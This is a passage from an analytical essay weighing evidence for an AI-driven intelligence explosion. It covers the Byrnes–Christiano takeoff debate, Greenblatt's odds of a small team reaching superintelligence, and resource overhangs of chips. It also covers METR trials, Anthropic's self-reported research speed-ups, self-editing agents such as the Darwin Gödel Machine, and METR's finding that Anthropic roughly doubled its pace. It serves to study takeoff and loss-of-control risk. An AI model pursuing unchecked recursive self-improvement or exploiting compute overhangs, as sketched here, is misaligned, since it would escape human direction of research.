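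The obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where they would be extremely profitable. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases are a weak comparison, since nobody spent billions of dollars trying to improve them. His better point is that math problems can have short solutions that take a very long time to find.

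He also argues that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck, something to keep a promising new AI below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. This is less persuasive, because nobody has built such an AI, and engineers often discover what is difficult about a machine only when they try to build it.

Christiano and Byrnes argued about the economic evidence in 2023, when the new AI systems were earning about $1 billion a year. Byrnes said that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about sales of language models, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive substance decays. He thought anyone could have foreseen a billion-dollar AI industry, since translation alone was worth about $60 billion a year. Christiano replied that if ordinary AI transformed the world first, the arrival of the kind of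 AI Byrnes expected would not be a sudden takeoff in the sense that mattered. He concluded that Byrnes must expect language models to level off, and asked why that should happen after $1 trillion of yearly impact rather than before or after $10 trillion.

Christiano's question gives a rough way to measure the update. Suppose Byrnes's view implied that language models would level off somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion a year, with an equal chance in each of the four tenfold steps. OpenAI and Anthropic together now appear to bring in more than $100 billion a year, so AI has passed two of the four steps, which rules out half of the outcomes his view allowed. Compared with a view that implied growth through all four steps, his is now half as likely as before. The equal chances are an assumption, and Byrnes objected to having this kind of prediction attributed to him, but some such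 calculation is hard to avoid if his view is to imply anything about the world before takeoff.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reached the same figure by judgement when he replied to Byrnes in 2025. He said that the classic foom view had become less likely but was not falsified, because, unlike the gradual view, it had not predicted the huge investment in AI. He thought this evidence favoured the gradual view by about two to one. He also expected a new kind of AI to appear first in a poor version that used a lot of compute, as many technologies do, and later in a good version that used less.

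Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to something close to the full strong version. In this scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that nobody has deliberately held the other groups back, and he said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagreed. He gave about 10 percent to a less extreme surprise, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years of ordinary progress before it fully automates AI research.

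The larger number is for a jump in a project of any size, and the investment boom may have made such a jump more dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2008 list of reasons for uneven progress included "resource overhangs", which are stores of resources that an AI could suddenly gain access to. The chips that companies have bought for language models could become such an overhang. Byrnes thinks the world may have enough of them to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs of the kind he describes. In that case, the spending that counts against S3 and S4 would make S1 more plausible, though the owners of the chips would have a large advantage over small projects.

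Two to one is probably a little low by now. Spending has grown a lot since Greenblatt wrote, and the record on compute and shared methods is also evidence about how AI progress works in general. These facts are too closely connected to count as independent, so a factor of between two and five against Byrnes's version seems fair. That would lower a 10 percent probability to between 2 and 5 percent, and a 50 percent probability to between 17 and 33 percent. The update against the same takeoff from language models should be much larger, because S4 has already failed for them and S3 very nearly has.

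## How much of AI research can AI do today?

Claim C1, that AI speeds up AI research, is the easiest part of the core version to test, because we don't have to wait for full automation. But most of the evidence is about programming. The time people save on code still has to let them finish more research, and that research has to improve algorithms sooner than they would have improved anyway, with part of the gain lost at each step.

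### From faster coding to better algorithms

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor because coding is only part of the work, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, she works 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double her speed.

Her experiments also need chips, and faster coding doesn't give her more of them. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 1.8-fold labour speed-up raises the pace only 1.4-fold.

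The effect of a faster pace on algorithms depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β both equal 1 in the earlier growth equation, and algorithmic efficiency would triple every year without AI, a 1.4-fold boost that never grows speeds up progress only at first. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate. Algorithms end up about 40 percent more efficient than they would have been, which is a lead of less than four months. So for C2 and C3, the size of today's uplift matters less than whether it keeps rising.

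### Trials with and without AI

The best-known controlled test is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

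The programmers took 19 percent longer per job with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the programmers used tools from early 2025, fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, and they knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to offer. Their misjudgment of AI's effect matters more. They believed that AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, the fourfold uplift they reported would be about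 2.7-fold, though there is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the original programmers, and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

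By then many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the study, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some jobs in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI saves 20 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. The average saving is 34 percent. If he keeps those two jobs out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 20 percent, however carefully it runs the trial.

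METR concluded that its figures were probably too low and were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, had also made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once could no longer say how long any one job had taken them. METR has considered assigning whole people, rather than single jobs, to work with or without AI, but expects that even more of the keenest AI users would then decline to take part.

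Both trials timed programming jobs rather than research, so neither is the test of C1 set out earlier. A leading developer is unlikely to run that test, because it would have to make half of its researchers give up AI for several months.

METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, which gave time savings of between 1.5-fold and 13-fold. These figures can overstate the gain, because people use AI for many things they would not have done by hand. Epoch AI makes this point about the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without AI they would have built less, or something different, so the time they appear to save is an upper limit on what they gain. If someone spends half an hour with AI on a chart that would have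 taken ten hours by hand, the time saving is twentyfold. But if the chart was worth only an hour of her time, she has gained half an hour.

### What eight times the code implies

Anthropic reported a much larger number in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026): its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa tried to estimate how large the gain would be if each line of code were still worth as much as before.

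Amdahl's law makes an eightfold increase in code hard to explain, because it assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, speeding up the coding could at most double her research output, and she would need only twice as much code. If she produces eight times as much, then either she has changed how she works, perhaps by running many more checks for each idea, or much of the code is worth very little.

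In Kwa's simplest model, the mix of code and other research work can change, and research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He then varied σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other kinds of research work.

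| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of their time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a modest speed-up is enough, because they would spend nearly all day coding. Kwa admits that the effects cancel so neatly only by coincidence, because 8 is close to the square of e, about 7.4. In a version that assumes AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

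All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per job when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central guess of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and gives an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times, while by his account the models' style barely changed.

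Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on both of METR's trials, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, which Kwa's simplest formula would convert to an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but Rush's guesses look no worse than his. So the eightfold figure is decent evidence that AI makes Anthropic's researchers noticeably more productive, but it can't show whether the uplift is above 2.

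These estimates also leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, so they may be too low. But they apply to individual researchers, and the shortage of chips still reduces the effect on the company. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research and development as a whole by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### What the developers report about themselves

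The other figures from inside AI companies are also self-reported, and outsiders can check very few of them. The figures look more similar than they are because their definitions differ.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines in Anthropic's main codebase that can be traced to Claude, and the true share may be higher because the tracing has gaps. It doesn't cover who chose the tasks or who had to read the code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

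Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and nothing was at AL5.

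According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own product to grade that product. The rise since February is more credible than the level itself, provided that the graders applied the same standard to both dates.

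Even at face value, 26 percent is a share of the work, not a speedup. If that work had taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, while the rest went no faster, people would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. Claude collaborates without leading on a much larger share of the work, and the index doesn't measure how much time that saves.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, though, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for this supervision, but supervision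 takes time, and OpenAI does not report how much.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so the ratio shows little beyond heavy use. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its chip supply had grown too. Perhaps most informatively, high-level planning accounted for only a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced.

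### Loops with a score to improve

AI does best when a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

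These figures are self-reported too, and Anthropic warns against reading them as savings on real training runs, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, where human competitors had already found many of the easy improvements, the agents' progress soon levelled off.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on code that engineers had already tuned. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important routine used to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law again limited the gain, since the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, judging from these two figures. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve,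 so this was a real feedback loop, but at 1 percent per round it would be very slow.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, comes closer to Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them. Its developers reported that over 80 rounds its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. But the agent rewrote only its tools and working methods, while the underlying language model stayed the same. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process were fixed too. These fixed parts correspond to Yudkowsky's protected level, and they contained most of the system's ability.

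Test scores may also overstate how well such a system performs. In March 2026, METR reported in one of its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. A loop that keeps whatever scores best would not filter out those fixes.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, letting them design all their own experiments on whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer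 cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had almost nothing left to gain by this measure, so the experiment could not show whether progress would have sped up or stalled in a longer loop.

### Research without an answer key

Research also involves choosing what to score. To test agents on this, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to write its own paper. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent could not look up the answers because they were not online. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers.

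The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit and extra money for chips. They did all the engineering. They rented machines, repaired them when they crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

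The papers were still poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible and even ambitious ideas, then dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

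AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design a better study. This suggests that models may be better at criticising research than at doing it, in which case developers could use the criticism to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

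Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, so the problem was probably not specific to one company's model. Developers have since released stronger models, and given the benchmark jumps of the past year, it would be rash to assume that they would fail too.

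AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Acceptance by human reviewers also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of those the first accepted.

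How much these failures matter for C1 depends on how much of AI progress needs this sort of research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic argues that not much of it does, because large ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. The company says that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people can do that small fraction of the work and leave the rest to Claude.

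If choosing directions takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, Amdahl's law allows her to work twenty times as fast. This is a reasonable argument for an uplift well above today's. But she would also have to find twenty times as many directions worth pursuing, which would be hard for anyone, and have enough computing power to run experiments at that pace.

Anthropic has some early evidence that Claude could also help choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, about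 five months later, had it 64 percent of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20 percent of the time. So a model may already be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but to replace her it would also have to match the choices she makes when her work is going well.

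## Is AI progress as a whole getting faster because of AI?

AI help with code and experiments matters to the core version only if it makes better models arrive sooner. Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess whether it did from public test scores and what developers chose to disclose. The best evidence now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on one leading developer's internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind that judgement from the public version.

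### What METR examined

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, records of how efficiently it trained its models over time, and internal surveys on how much AI helped each team. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

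To compare models over time, METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included three internal models that the public had never seen. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, and the last of them finished training in September or October. Because these models had no public release dates, METR could place them on the same timeline as the public ones by using the day most Anthropic employees got access, as Markus Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

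### What METR concluded

Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. Most of the METR team judged that the true pace of progress on well-specified tasks was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

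METR had not expected this, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. It had thought a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed appeared earlier, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

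METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic used more compute each year, but that growth had not sped up, so better methods would have to account for the acceleration. If compute and methods had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier gains, and compute's contribution stayed the same, the contribution from methods would have to triple for the total to double. Either Anthropic's methods are improving much faster than before, or they have become especially good at raising the kinds of scores the index counts.

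METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although the researchers described "signs of life".

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. If that is right, the shortage of chips for experiments, which looked like the most serious threat to C2 (the claim that the loop can sustain its own acceleration), is not yet holding back progress at Anthropic. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

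### What readers can't check

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

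Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The worry is reasonable, but a company with valuable trade secrets would say the same in any case, and readers cannot tell how much of the redacted text would have helped a competitor.

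METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), citing METR's account of the process, notes that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the process. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the main estimate. The larger problem is that METR worked from data that Anthropic had collected and selected, and nobody else can repeat the exercise.

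### How solid is the figure of two?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choices METR had to make before drawing a trend line, and some of those choices matter a great deal.

One concerns how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. If a new model solves another tenth of the tasks, the improvement could be small or large, depending on how much harder those tasks are than the ones earlier models could solve. When METR varied its assumption about this, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

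The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included, and falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A modest error would be enough for the first explanation. If the measured rate before October 2025 was about a quarter too low, a true speed-up of 1.4 would look like 1.9.

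METR's baseline may also be slow because almost a year of it predates Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in February 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI analysed public models and found that progress from 2023 onwards had accelerated rather than followed a straight line, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a single jump in scores, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Part of the contrast may therefore come from a technique that people invented.

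AECI is made up of tasks with clear goals that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR says its estimate may be too high for messier work. Two weeks later, METR published new tests of skills that matter for AI research, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models did badly on the new tasks that required judgement. They designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and says they did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who gave agents unpublished research questions.

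AI could therefore be improving twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, but much more slowly at choosing what to work on. The doubled pace could even make the gap between the two skills grow faster.

### Is AI the reason?

Even if the acceleration is real, something other than AI may have caused it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first became steeper. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

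METR seems to have attributed the speed-up more to AI over time mainly because it lasted. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* puts the argument, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might start an acceleration but would not keep it going for a year. This is plausible for a single breakthrough, but less so for hiring, because a company can keep hiring, and even less so for chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a faster-growing supply of chips for experiments could also speed up research, and a company whose revenue grows as quickly as Anthropic's can afford many of them.

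AI could plausibly have sped up progress by making more experiments practical. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. This account avoids a weakness of the figures on lines of code, since it concerns experiments that would otherwise never have happened. It also fits METR's view that AI contributes mostly by assisting people.

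Anthropic's staff polls add little evidence. Employees voted with emoji in Slack on how much more productive the best internal model made them. The average in October was about twelvefold, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold uplift with no extra compute would make research almost four times as fast, which is not very far from the tripling of everything except compute suggested above. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people gave little thought to their answers and one person's output is not the same as the company's pace. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and had noticed that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

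The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In METR's survey of technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In November, OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, when asked separately, 30 percent of its compute. If a team with agents would do as well with 60 percent of its people, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is still only an opinion, since the trade was hypothetical, but it is much lower than twelvefold.

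So the 80 percent figure is a guess by well-informed people who saw more than they could publish. It deserves more weight than a company's own estimate but much less than a measurement. The weaker claim, that AI caused a substantial part of Anthropic's acceleration, is probably true. It is the strongest support so far for claim C1 (AI speeds up AI research), although nobody has yet run the controlled trial that would test C1 properly.

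### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's own figures had been rising slowly for months. Its public Risk Report in August said AI was speeding up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

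KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's objection that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a separate review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence wasn't clearly false, but "not yet two" gives a quite different impression from "probably a little under two, possibly over", and only the first reached the public in August.

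Anthropic next gave estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with each new model. It put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

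The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are better understood as successive estimates of the same slope, each with a little more data, than as evidence that the acceleration is itself speeding up. If the trend really did become twice as steep in late 2025, early estimates would tend to understate the change, and later ones would rise as more models followed the steeper line. METR's confidence interval includes all three numbers.

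McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". It could help most by including the reasoning behind the 80 percent, or at least the current growth rate of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency. This information is the most relevant to C2, so Anthropic is probably also most reluctant to let competitors see it.

### Why the public trend looks steadier

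Public benchmark scores show much less of a change. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best public score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, the best score rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year, which is slightly faster than the trend but far from double it.

Unreleased models explain some of the difference. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line, which rose by about 13.6 points a year, so it reached that score roughly five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was 1 point above the same line. The three internal models fit a lasting change in the trend better than a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The public models alone would be consistent with such a jump, which perhaps happened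 because Mythos was an unusually large model.

But secrecy can't explain everything, because a fixed delay in releasing models hides an acceleration only for as long as the delay itself. If every company released its models six months after first using them, the public curve would have the same shape as the private one, six months later. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the change should have begun to appear in models released in the summer of 2026, unless companies were holding their models back for longer and longer.

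A simpler explanation is that Anthropic sped up more than the industry did. The public trend follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind can double its own pace by catching up without speeding up the trend. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers also supports this explanation. The evidence that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed is much weaker than the evidence that Anthropic's has.

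The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth rate rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total, in which case the whole industry will have accelerated.

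### Naam's objection

The most interesting sceptical case came from Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, in September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared. He distinguished how capable AI is from how fast it improves, and argued that AI can be impressive and help researchers a lot without making progress any faster from one year to the next. He also pointed to OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where he saw a flat line instead of the exponential rise on METR's chart of time horizons.

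New data from OpenAI have since weakened the claim of a flat line. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 percent for four- to eight-hour tasks. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

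In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies that the real-world horizon, which he measures at 80 percent success, still grows far more slowly than the forecasts imply. Both sides may be right about the same data. Fitting the simplest METR-style curve through OpenAI's two points for each month, with the tasks counted as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50 percent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These are extrapolations from very little data, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside it. But they show how an agent can become much more likely to succeed at long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before at short ones.

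The 80 percent horizon may matter more for the loop than the 50 percent horizon, because someone has to check everything an agent does if it fails half the time. Success also varied by type of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. His case therefore can't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, and that finding can't show that OpenAI has doubled its pace. METR does answer the more general objection that nobody outside the companies had found any increase in the rate of progress that they could attribute to AI. It believes it has found one, on well-specified tasks at one company. Nobody has observed an intelligence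 explosion in the sixty years since Good's article, but that shows little while people still direct the research.

### Why doubling the pace doesn't show a self-sustaining loop

A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is consistent with feedback loops of very different strengths. As an example, assume that λ and β equal 1 in the growth equation, and that people and chips alone would triple research effort, and hence efficiency, every year. The pace they would sustain without AI is set to 1, and AI has just raised it to 2. The strength of the loop is the percentage rise in research effort that AI brings when efficiency improves by one percent, and a loop needs a strength above 1 to accelerate on its own.

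| Strength of the loop | Pace now | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed boost) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

In the first row, AI doubles research effort once and gives no further boost, so the pace falls back, as it did with the 1.4-fold boost in the previous section. At half the required strength, AI's growing help exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and the pace stays doubled. At 0.8, the pace rises for a while, then levels off at 5 times the original pace, which would be a huge change in the world even without self-sustaining acceleration. Progress in the last row is far faster than training runs would allow, so the table is useful only for comparing the rows.

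METR's estimate rules out little of this. A fixed boost would make the first year about 1.5 times as fast as normal on average, which is at the bottom of METR's confidence interval. The central estimate of 1.9 fits better with a growing boost, which is expected if models keep improving. But the models have improved partly because Anthropic trained them with more compute each year. That growth in compute comes from outside the software loop, and C2 requires progress to keep accelerating without it.

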